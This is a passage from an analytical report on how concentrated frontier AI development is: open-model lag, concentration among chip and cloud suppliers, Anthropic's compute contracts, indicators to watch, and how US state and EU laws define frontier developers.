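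If one leading developer stopped releasing weights, the lag would barely change, because it depends on the best open model, whoever releases it. On September 1, the best was Moonshot's Kimi K3, with an ECI of 157.3. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 2.1 points lower, which is less than two months of progress. If every Chinese developer stopped, Amazon's Ergo would still be available. On Raschka's figures, the loss of all Chinese releases would have added at most 84 days to the lag in early December. An agreement to slow the spread of capabilities by much more than that would also have to include American developers of open models.

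If all of them stopped, the number of people with copies of existing models could still grow, and some would improve their copies through post-training, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.2. But without new base models, they would probably fall further behind. If the closed frontier kept rising by 14 points a year, a gap of 8 points would become 22 after one year, minus any gains the holders made themselves. The number of organizations at the leader's level would then depend mainly on how many could train such a model themselves.

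## Counting cloud providers and chip suppliers

Training a new leading model takes a lot of chips, so a government could try to correct AI development through the companies that design, make and rent out those chips. A few firms do nearly all the work at most steps of this supply chain, and a single firm does all of it at one step.

### Who owns the chips

Five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes almost 4 million of Google's roughly 5 million H100 equivalents to TPUs, the chips Google designs. The other four own mostly Nvidia chips. Meta had about 2.3 million H100 equivalents, and Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together had roughly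 7 million.

Only four of the five are cloud providers. The fifth, Meta, has no cloud division and rents extra capacity from Google and CoreWeave. A cloud provider can control access to chips it does not own. Microsoft, for example, rents some chips from smaller cloud companies and rents them out again. Epoch AI also credits some chips to a single company even though outside investors or a data center developer own part of them.

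Akimitsu puts the HHI of the cloud market at 1,410, equivalent to about seven equal-sized firms and below the 1,800 mark for a highly concentrated market. The three largest firms have 63% of the market. These figures are a proxy for the concentration of AI computing capacity, because they use revenue from all cloud infrastructure, including ordinary websites and databases, instead of the number of AI chips each company has installed. As a rough check, Epoch AI's ownership figures imply an HHI of about 1,150 to 1,600, depending on how the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle is split among them, so the proxy is probably fairly accurate.

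### From chip designers to lithography machines

Concentration rises steeply further up the chain:

| Step | Largest suppliers | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | Top three: 63% | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | Top three: 74% | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| AI chips | One firm: 86% | None given | – |
| High-bandwidth memory | Largest of three: 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC: 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
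| EUV lithography machines | ASML: 100% | About 10,000 | 1 |

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all the high-bandwidth memory. The largest has 57% of the market, and the other two have roughly 21% or 22% each, based on a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of 4,174. The Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90% of advanced packaging, which joins the processor and this memory into a working AI chip. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines.

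Akimitsu sums the squared shares of named firms only, so each HHI is a lower bound. This makes little difference for packaging, where the HHI would rise only from 8,100 to 8,200 even if one other firm did the remaining 10%. The underlying shares are less certain, because most of those for the chip industry are estimates by analysts and market trackers. Akimitsu labels each figure as measured, derived, modelled or a proxy.

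An HHI can be misleadingly high if the market is defined too narrowly. Akimitsu argues that this isn't a problem for packaging or lithography, because a chip maker has hardly any substitute for either. That seems right in the short run, although *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* cites a view that manufacturers could make advanced chips without EUV machines, but considerably less efficiently.

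The figure for AI chips is the hardest to interpret. Akimitsu cites estimates that one firm, evidently Nvidia, supplies about 86% of them, which would put the HHI at 7,400 or more. But in Epoch AI's data, Google's TPUs make up almost a fifth of the world's AI compute, so Nvidia's share can be at most about 80%. The 86% may leave out chips that Google makes for its own use.

Nvidia's share is probably falling, though the published figures measure different things. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* put it above 90% in early 2024, but only for graphics processors, which exclude TPUs. The decline is clearest in China, where Epoch AI finds that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power, at least by the chips' rated speed. Huawei took the lead after the United States tightened its export controls and Nvidia paused official sales in China.

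Beyond ASML, the supply chain extends to raw materials, where the bottleneck is usually a country. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal that some chips need, so primary gallium production has an HHI of 9,804. Akimitsu explains why gallium's low price is a poor measure of China's power over chip makers. A rise in an input's price raises a product's cost only in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If gallium were a thousandth of a chip's cost, doubling its price would make the chip 0.1% more expensive, but without gallium the manufacturer could not make the chip. China banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024. Other countries could recover the metal from aluminium ore they already refine, but they would first have to build the equipment.

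### What makes compute governable

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* argues that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent because it is detectable, excludable, quantifiable and made by few companies.

On detection, the paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centers of the size used to train GPT-4 existed in 2023. But most data centers also do ordinary computing, so an outsider who finds a large one still does not know whether anyone is training a model there.

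Whoever has a chip can easily exclude a customer by disconnecting them, because customers send the chip instructions over a network. A chip doing one customer's work is also unavailable to others. Algorithms are much harder to withhold. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm.

An inspector can quantify compute by counting chips and looking up their speed, memory and connections, but there is no comparable specification for a team of researchers. The supply chain is also hard to enter. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines took several decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a new competitor could not quickly replace a supplier that withdrew.

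A trained model, by contrast, is hard to detect and quantify, so the paper argues for governing development as well as deployment. It compares this to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers the ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons. But the paper's 19 authors disagree about which specific policies are desirable. They say some still need fundamental research, and warn that careless ones could threaten privacy and centralize power.

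### What each kind of firm could do

The table lists the main actions open to cloud and chip companies. The speeds are rough judgements because most of these actions are untested against a frontier developer.

| Action | Who could take it | How fast it acts | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse or end service | Cloud providers | Minutes technically; months if a contract requires notice | Developers that rent chips |
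| Identify customers | Cloud providers and chip sellers | At the next contract or sale | New and renewing customers, unless they hide behind another company |
| Report large training runs | Cloud providers and developers | During the run or before it starts | Customers above a threshold, unless they split the work |
| Withhold new chips | Chip designers and TSMC | Several months | Every buyer of new chips |
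| Track chips | Chip designers, through a registry | One to two years | Whoever holds registered chips |
| Build limits into chips | Chip designers | Several years | Buyers of the new designs |
| Withhold lithography machines | ASML | Years | Chip manufacturers, and through them their customers |

Ending service is the only action here that can stop a run already under way. A cloud provider needs to know who its customers are to refuse a dangerous one, but identifying them does not stop anything by itself.

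To report a large run, a cloud provider can calculate the most computation a customer could have used by multiplying the number of rented chips by their peak speed and the length of the rental. For 29,000 H100s over 100 days, the maximum is about 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and at a realistic 40% utilization the customer would have used about 10<sup>26</sup>. The provider can use this calculation to rule out a run of that size for most of its customers. For a large customer, the provider has more difficulty telling whether the chips are training one model, training several or answering users' questions. A customer could also divide the work among three providers so that none of them sees more than a third of it, although training across distant sites is less efficient. Detecting such a split would require the providers to report to a common authority.

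Withholding chips works slowly because the existing ones keep running. If every supplier had stopped selling AI chips at the end of 2025, the world would still have had 20 million H100e, with about 6 million in use by the five leading developers. OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the five could have kept growing for up to ten months just by taking over chips from other users, if those users had been willing to give them up. A halt at ASML would take even longer to have an effect because chip makers would keep using the machines they already have.

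Tracking chips is more practical than it sounds because the stock is growing so quickly. The world's AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. If that continued, a registry that listed only new chips would cover about two-thirds of all compute after one year and almost 90% after two. Limits built into new chips would spread just as quickly, once designers had worked out how to build them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests, for example, restricting how many chips can connect to each other, or making a risky training run impossible unless several parties approve it.

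### How many suppliers one developer has

Anthropic is a useful example because it rents nearly all its compute and has recently disclosed much of what it has agreed to pay. Many of the published figures come from its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that Anthropic owes the three companies large minimum payments whether or not it uses their capacity. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* gives the terms of Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX.

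Anthropic also rents from much smaller companies. *Anthropic signs $35B cloud deal with Nvidia-backed provider* (De Andres, 2026) describes its agreements with Lambda and Nscale, and *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes one with Volta. *Anthropic just made a staggering $35 billion bet on Claude* (Tom's Guide) also reports a data center project with Fluidstack.

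| Supplier | Commitment | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | IBTimes UK |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | Through 2033 | Hindustan Times |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Through 2036 | Hindustan Times |
| Fluidstack | $50 billion | Announced in 2025 | Tom's Guide |
| Nscale | $45 billion | Six years | De Andres |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | Unknown | Hindustan Times |
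| Lambda | $35 billion | Unknown | De Andres |
| Volta | $10 billion | Six years | Stanciuc |
| CoreWeave | Unknown | Added in April 2026 | Epoch AI |

These nine suppliers account for about $530 billion, and SpaceX, Google and Amazon for about 65% of that. Other sources give different totals. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* covers less than a year of deals, while thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts all of Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Some of the gap may come from another $125–150 billion that Anthropic expects to pay Google and other providers for TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031.

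The totals understate how much Anthropic depends on SpaceX, because the contracts differ in length. Once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, Anthropic will pay it about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year. Anthropic's minimum commitments average about $11 billion a year to Amazon and about $16 billion to Google. Anthropic may well spend more than the minimum with both, and SpaceX may charge more for the same compute, but SpaceX could easily become its largest supplier.

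How many of the nine would have to act together depends on the goal. Stopping every training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would require nearly all of them, because a run of that size takes about 2.4% of the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025. At the 865 H100e per megawatt that Epoch AI assumed for Anthropic in 2025, Lambda's planned site in Texas, with a capacity of about 350 megawatts, could hold about 300,000 H100e, enough for ten such runs at once.

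Losing fewer suppliers would be enough to keep Anthropic from competing for the lead. If the largest training runs have kept growing at their historical rate, one now takes about 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, or 870,000 H100e for 100 days. Without SpaceX, Google and Amazon, Anthropic would probably struggle to find that much compute, at least until its smaller suppliers finish their data centers. These three companies could therefore slow Anthropic considerably, but they might not be able to stop it.

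Contracts would also delay a voluntary refusal. Neither Anthropic nor SpaceX can cancel their agreements until January or March 2027, depending on the agreement, and after that cancelling requires 90 days' notice. SpaceX would have a strong reason not to cancel, because one customer, which Bloomberg reported was Anthropic, provided 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

Microsoft, Amazon, Google and CoreWeave supply compute to both OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI also rents from Oracle. A rule covering those four shared suppliers would apply to much of both developers' compute, but each developer has at least one other big supplier.

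### Whether suppliers are better correction points than developers

The best argument for working through suppliers is that it doesn't depend on the developer's cooperation. A company that ignores a law or breaks a promise still needs chips. But if the developer is willing to comply, ordering it to act is simpler and faster. In ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, the software executive Jan Karstens says Anthropic was ordered in summer 2026 to block foreign nationals from its top models. He says the only way to comply in time was to switch the models off for everyone. Cutting them off through Anthropic's suppliers would have meant dealing with several companies.

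Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all have labs that train large models, so Oracle is the only one of the five hyperscalers that isn't also a developer. Asking Google's cloud division to police Google DeepMind would be self-regulation. Suppliers further up the chain could still police these companies, because Meta buys most of its chips from Nvidia and Google almost certainly depends on TSMC. However, this would only affect new chips, and Google already has the equivalent of 5 million H100s.

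Suppliers also own parts of their customers. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and holds a stake of roughly 9%, according to Hindustan Times. Cen and colleagues document many similar ties:

- Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, which has promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.
- Nvidia has invested in xAI. In February 2026, it was also negotiating an investment in OpenAI, which news reports put at anything from $20 billion to $100 billion.
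- Oracle has invested in Cohere, a Canadian developer that also uses its cloud.
- ASML, the sole maker of EUV machines, owns about 11% of Mistral and has a seat on its strategic committee.

A supplier that cut off one of these developers would lose a customer and reduce the value of its own investment. De Andres reports that Nvidia invests in Lambda, sells it chips and also holds the lease on Lambda's Texas data center.

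An investor is in some ways well placed to correct a dangerous project, since it may learn about the project early and can put pressure on management. A law could also require it to act against its financial interests. The opposite risk is that a supplier will be too eager to cut off a competitor. Anthropic warns in its filing that the cloud companies could favour their own AI models over Anthropic's. I would therefore have a public authority decide whether to end service, and have the cloud company only carry out that decision.

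Such an authority would need to know more than a cloud provider can see. The provider knows that a customer is using 50,000 chips, but not whether the resulting model will be good at designing weapons. A small run can also be dangerous, for example if someone uses post-training to improve an existing model's hacking skills. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* concedes that specialized models may need little compute, and that better algorithms will reduce how much everyone needs. The usual reply is that a run's size only has to show whether it deserves a closer look. That is reasonable for frontier models, but the closer look would require the developer's cooperation, or at least access to its models.

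Another weakness is that Huawei gives Chinese developers chips that no American supplier can withhold. Chinese companies own roughly one million H100e, enough for more than 30 simultaneous runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI also cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that smugglers shipped more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips to China in 2024 despite export controls, but it doubts that smuggling can supply the millions China would need to come close to the American total. The controls therefore probably do limit how fast Chinese developers can grow, but they also give China more reason to build its own supply chain, which would reduce foreign suppliers' power over those developers.

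The companies furthest up the chain answer to governments that have priorities other than AI safety, such as exports, jobs and military strength. Policy on chips can also change quickly. Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that Nvidia was preparing to sell its more advanced H200 in China, only months after tighter controls had halted its official exports there. Still, American export controls on chipmaking equipment show that governments can use these bottlenecks when they want to. Using all of them for AI safety would require at least the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea to agree, and Huawei would still be free to supply Chinese developers unless China joined. By contrast, the eight developers within nine months of the lead answer to only two governments, the United States and China.

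## Judging whether concentration is stable or eroding

Negotiating a policy aimed at the eight developers within nine months of the lead could take years, and their number may change by then. People who try to predict this change often confuse the leaders' share of the world's AI compute with the time everyone else needs to match the leaders' current capabilities. That lag does not necessarily grow when the share does. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, yet the average lag of open-weight models rose only from three months to four.

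### The leaders' growing share

OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has directly disclosed its capacity over several years. It had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew faster, roughly quadrupling each year from 103,000 H100 equivalents to 386,000 and then 1.7 million. The total AI compute ever sold worldwide only tripled in 2025, so OpenAI's share of it rose from about 6% to 9%.

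Epoch AI illustrates where this could lead. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

$$\text{share after } t \text{ years} = 20\% \times \left(\tfrac{4}{3}\right)^{t}$$

At this rate, the share would reach 40% after 2.4 years, 80% after 4.8 and 100% after 5.6, so its growth has to slow by then. If the combined share of the five leading developers grew this fast from its current 38%, they would be using 100% in a little over three years.

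The effect on other developers would be small at first. In the illustration, the compute of everyone outside the top two still grows 2.75-fold in the first year, but by only 28% in the fifth. This may be one reason the rising share has not yet lengthened the lag much.

The timing depends heavily on the two growth rates. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If that continues, the total stock will eventually grow at the same rate. The top two would then double their share in a year and a half if they kept quadrupling their compute each year, but would need almost four years if they only tripled it.

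Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the recent growth of the leaders' compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic's accounts support the first figure. Income Magazine's *Anthropic raportează venituri trimestriale de 17 miliarde de dolari* (2026) reports that the company's infrastructure and compute costs in the first nine months of 2026 were 329% higher than a year earlier, or 4.3 times as high.

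Spending can grow faster or slower than computing power. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, and at that rate a fourfold increase in spending, like Anthropic's, buys 5.2 times the compute. But the price of renting a GPU (the type of chip Nvidia sells) rose by about 30% in early 2026, and at the higher price that increase buys only 3.1 times the compute. The same conversion gives OpenAI growth of 2.3- to 3.9-fold. The world's compute is growing about 2.5-fold, so Anthropic's share is almost certainly rising, and OpenAI's probably is too.

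Eventually the two companies will run out of other users to take chips from, and their compute could then grow only as fast as the world's total production. Epoch AI calculates that continuing to quadruple their compute would require capital expenditure on AI to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, which is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. OpenAI's plans already imply a slowdown. It forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, and if that means 12, its power capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold.

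### SpaceX rents to its competitors

Compute can also become more concentrated when one leading developer rents its chips to another. Besides leasing Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, SpaceX agreed to provide Google with 110,000 Nvidia GPUs from October 2026 to June 2029. Google pays $920 million a month, or about $30 billion in total, according to ETV Bharat's *Following Anthropic, Google Is Also Set To Pay SpaceX In Billions* (2026). Google called this "bridge capacity" to meet demand from business customers, so the chips may contribute little to Google DeepMind's research.

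Such deals don't change the five developers' combined share, because the chips stay within the group, but they do change the HHI. Moving the 280,000 H100e at Colossus 1 from SpaceXAI to Anthropic, with all other figures as they were in December 2025, raises the HHI among the five from 2,220 to about 2,350. The effective number of equal-sized firms falls from 4.5 to 4.3.

The change may not last. *SpaceX lands major AI computing contracts with Anthropic, Google* (Tekin, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, described the Anthropic lease as short-term and said SpaceX wanted to keep the option of reclaiming the capacity. SpaceX also kept competing. Three months after agreeing to lease out Colossus 1, it released Grok 4.6, which was about six months behind the leader. Because SpaceX was also building new capacity quickly, the lease is weak evidence that a developer can give up a large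 part of its compute and keep its place.

Anyone tracking shares over time needs to check when each lease began. Epoch AI's table of record-setting data centers lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 even for September 2024, when xAI was still using it.

### Why followers can catch up without overtaking

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains how capabilities can spread while the leaders stay ahead. Its model tracks compute efficiency, the performance a developer gets from each dollar of training compute. Efficiency improves when chips get cheaper and when algorithms need fewer operations. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

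Better efficiency lets more organizations afford a given capability (the access effect) and lets each developer train a better model on the same budget (the performance effect). Suppose a capability costs $4 billion to train today and efficiency improves fourfold a year. A developer that spends $1 billion on a training run reaches it in one year, a company that spends $100 million in 2.7 years, and a research group that spends $1 million in six. But by the time the $100 million company gets there, the $1 billion developer can train a model that would have cost $40 billion at the start.

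If compute and efficiency grow at steady rates, the model gives a simple formula for the lag in years:

$$\text{lag} = \frac{\ln(\text{leader's compute} \div \text{follower's compute})}{\ln(\text{yearly growth factor of follower's compute} \times \text{efficiency})}$$

Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and triples it each year, while efficiency improves fourfold. Its effective compute then grows twelvefold a year, and it lags the leader by 11 months. If the leader's relative advantage grows by a third each year, as in Epoch AI's illustration, the lag lengthens by only about six weeks a year. Leaders can therefore gain a much larger share of compute without getting many months further ahead.

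Real followers seem to lag less than the formula predicts. Voronoi's *The Costs of AI Companies* gives research and development compute costs of $4.1 billion for Anthropic, $0.18 billion for Z.ai and $0.14 billion for MiniMax. With these figures and the same growth rates, the formula predicts lags of 15 months for Z.ai and 16 for MiniMax, but the measured lags are about 9 and 13 months. This is a rough test because the spending figures cover different periods, but the result fits the evidence that followers learn from the leaders as well as from their own experiments.

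Pilz and colleagues discuss several ways reality departs from their basic model, which assumes constant investment and equal access to better methods. The largest companies have increased their spending faster than others, which widens their lead. They also keep more of their methods secret. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Releasing or stealing a model's weights can narrow the lead, because others can then skip the cost of training. The basic model is conceptual and does not estimate how large these effects are.

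### How much of the lead comes from compute

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, try to measure the role of compute. The three MIT researchers collected data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, including their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. They then estimated this regression:

$$\ln\left(\frac{y}{1-y}\right) = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10}(c) + \delta + \nu + \varepsilon$$

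*y* is the score, adjusted for guessing, and *c* is training compute. The period effect *δ* captures progress shared across the industry, the developer effect *ν* captures a company's own know-how, or "secret sauce", and *ε* captures what is specific to each model. The estimate of *β<sub>c</sub>* is 0.79, so ten times as much compute raises a score of 50% to about 69%.

Dividing any of the other effects by 0.79 converts it to compute, in powers of ten. The effect for the last period is 0.69, and 10<sup>0.69/0.79</sup> is about 7.5, so a model from late 2024 performed as well as one from early 2023 that used 7.5 times as much compute. The differences in know-how between companies are larger. Microsoft, mostly with small models, got about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, while DeepSeek got only 2.3 times as much.

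At the frontier, compute explains 80–90% of performance. It accounts for 77% of the performance of Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the study's first period, and 88% of the performance of GPT-4.5, the best in its last. Across all 809 models, however, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores.

Efficiency matters most below the frontier. The compute needed for a modest score of 15% fell 50-fold among the major developers, and almost 8,000-fold when counting small developers too. Shared progress and company know-how contributed about equally to the 50-fold drop. These results fit Pilz and colleagues' model well, since old capabilities came to need far less compute while the best models still required enormous training runs.

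The frontier result is less solid than it looks, because it relies on an outside estimate that GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP to train, about ten times Epoch AI's figure. With Epoch AI's figure and the same coefficient, the contribution of compute falls from 2.9 to 2.1 log-odds units, out of a total improvement of 2.5, so compute would still account for most of the improvement. The comparison also leaves out GPT-4, which was already available in the first period and much stronger than Llama 2. However, Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the outside estimates and found that scale was still the main driver.

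A bigger limitation is that the data end in March 2025 and exclude reasoning models. With ten of them added, frontier progress depended somewhat less on scale. The data also predate GPT-5, which beat GPT-4.5 and probably used far less training compute. The study is good evidence that a developer needed a lot of compute to lead in early 2025. It is weaker evidence for late 2026, although developers now also need a lot of compute for experiments and post-training.

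### Who has entered and who has left

The very top has been stable, with only three developers holding the ECI record since March 2023. The group just behind them has changed much more. xAI (now SpaceXAI), DeepSeek and Moonshot are among the eight developers within nine months of the lead, and all three were founded in 2023.

Among the newcomers, xAI relied on record amounts of compute, and DeepSeek relied on efficiency. Xiaomi entered more recently with its MiMo models.

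Other developers have dropped out or fallen behind. Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute both trained very large models in 2023, but neither has one near the frontier now. Mertens and colleagues counted the Chinese start-up 01.AI among the ten major developers, but it is not one of the 13 in the capability count. Mistral is still active but far behind the frontier.

Meta's case shows how hard it is to tell whether a rich company has left the frontier for good. In April 2026, Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money* described Meta and xAI as apparently unable to keep up. A month later, Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) argued that only five companies had been able to spend billions on a cutting-edge model, that three of them were not succeeding, and that there was no obvious reason to believe Meta ever would. By September,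 Meta was less than seven months behind the leaders and SpaceXAI less than six. Neither was leading, as the sceptics had said, but both were close enough to matter if the leaders stopped.

So far, new entrants have replenished the second group without displacing the leaders. Most recent entrants had a rich founder or a profitable parent company, and several other large companies could still enter.

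### What could tip the balance

*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) sorts possible futures by how interchangeable AI models become and how much capital it takes to build a competitive one. The table's last column adds each scenario's probable effect on the number of frontier developers.

| Scenario | Models | Capital needed | Likely effect on the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Interchangeable | Low | Many developers with short lags |
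| Brent Crude AI | Interchangeable | High | A few large developers, close together |
| Specialized Frontiers | Distinct in specialist fields | Low | Different leaders in different fields |
| Big AI | Distinct | High | A few large developers that pull away |

The present market is somewhere between Brent Crude AI and Big AI. Competing for the lead takes a lot of capital, but it is not yet clear how far customers will treat the best models as interchangeable. Gahntz concludes that chip and compute providers do well in all four scenarios, so concentration among suppliers could persist even if frontier development became less concentrated.

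**An investment bust.** The leading developers have made spending commitments that they can pay for only if they grow rapidly. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, with $70 billion due within 12 months, and that it had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. When the commitments totaled $518 billion, about 80% of that was non-cancellable, according to Big Technology's *Anthropic's IPO and Our Collective Leap Of Faith* (2026). Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, according to Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026).

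A bust doesn't look imminent. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) cites a calculation that Anthropic's revenue needs to grow by only about 2% a month through 2030 to cover its costs. In August, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to frontier growth. But there are signs of financial strain. Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle now spend more on capital investment than their operations bring in, and OpenAI sought $30 billion in its latest funding round but raised $11 billion.

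*How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (Wheeler, 2026) warns that dominant firms could absorb their rivals after a crash like those in the railroad industry, unless regulators act first. Google or Microsoft could probably survive a long slump more easily than a company that depends on investors. But a crash would also make chips cheaper for everyone still buying. The number of leading developers could therefore fall while the remaining followers caught up faster.

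**Commoditized models.** If cheaper models are good enough for most work, customers have less reason to pay extra for the best. The leading developers would then earn less and have less to spend on compute. Christian Klein, who runs the software company SAP, told Big Technology that his company doesn't always need the best model.

Pilz and colleagues' model suggests that this will happen for some tasks and not others. Where performance has a ceiling, followers catch up because the leaders can't improve much further. For example, programs could already recognize handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. In direct competition, such as stock trading or litigation, even a small lead can be worth a lot. Noahpinion applies similar reasoning to cybersecurity, where defenders may have to buy the best model because attackers might have it. Commoditization could therefore take away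 much of the leaders' revenue from office work but leave them dominant in some of the most dangerous fields.

**AI that speeds up its developers' own research** is the change most likely to make the lag grow. Pilz and colleagues note that leaders could run more automated researchers than anyone else, and more capable ones, to further improve their chips and algorithms. If this doubled the leaders' pace while a follower seven months behind continued at the old one, the leaders would make two years' progress in a year. The follower would then need another 19 months to get to the level the leaders had reached by then.

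Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling roughly every month. That would be about 4,000-fold growth in a year, so the trend cannot last long, and heavier use does not prove that research is going faster. Developers behind the frontier can also rent similar agents from the leaders or download slightly older ones. Agents would give the leaders a much greater advantage if the leaders kept their best research agents to themselves. A larger share of compute would then extend their lead more directly, because automated researchers run on chips.

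### Indicators to watch

The thresholds below are judgements about how large a change would have to be to count.

| Indicator | Latest value | Growing concentration | Eroding concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five leading developers' share of working compute | 38% (December 2025) | Above 47% | Below 33% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined share | 18% (December 2025) | 24% or more by the end of 2026 | 18% or less by the end of 2026 |
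| Developers within nine months of the lead | 8 (September 2026) | 5 or fewer | 11 or more |
| Average open-weight lag on the ECI | 4 months (January to May 2026) | More than 8 months | Less than 2 months |
| Holders of the ECI record | 3 companies since March 2023 | One company keeps it for a year | A fourth company takes it by more than the margin of error |
| SpaceX's leases | Two large contracts | Another leading developer leases out a major site | SpaceX takes back Colossus 1 for its own models |

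The rough 90% interval for the five developers' share runs from 33% to 47%, so a move within that range could be measurement error. The 24% figure for OpenAI and Anthropic is where Epoch AI's illustration puts them after one year. The count of developers within nine months should stay past its threshold for two readings in a row, because a single release can move several companies in or out. Each comparison should use the same version of the index and the same assumed delay between a chip's sale and its installation.

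Epoch AI's next year-end estimates of compute shares will probably arrive late, in September 2027 if they take as long as the last ones. Company accounts give earlier clues. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent $230 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI. Two consecutive quarterly declines in this spending would be a reasonable sign of a bust. If Anthropic's and OpenAI's compute spending kept rising while the five companies' spending fell, their share of compute would probably be growing even faster than in Epoch AI's illustration.

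## Checking which developers laws and agreements cover

By late 2026, the main laws and agreements on frontier AI were the European Union's AI Act and its Code of Practice, state laws in California, New York and Illinois, the commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024, and the White House Accord of September 2026. Eight developers were within nine months of the lead. Nearly all of these laws and agreements apply to the five American companies in that group, but none clearly applies to the other three, Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

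### Legal definitions of a frontier developer

The AI Act sets a developer's duties according to its models. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The company that offers the model must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is similarly capable, and a company can argue that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk despite being above the threshold. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the Commission's AI Office can enforce these rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones.

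The American states begin by defining the developer, and they use a threshold ten times higher. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law in an online archive of AI policy, defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Operations used in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also count. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share its controlling owner. Google's revenue therefore counts towards Google DeepMind's total, but Amazon's almost certainly doesn't count towards Anthropic's, because Amazon holds only about 9% of the company.

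Most of the duties in California's law apply only to large frontier developers. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents, but the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

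The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, use the same compute and revenue tests. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that New York originally defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. The amendment that replaced this spending test with a revenue test also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

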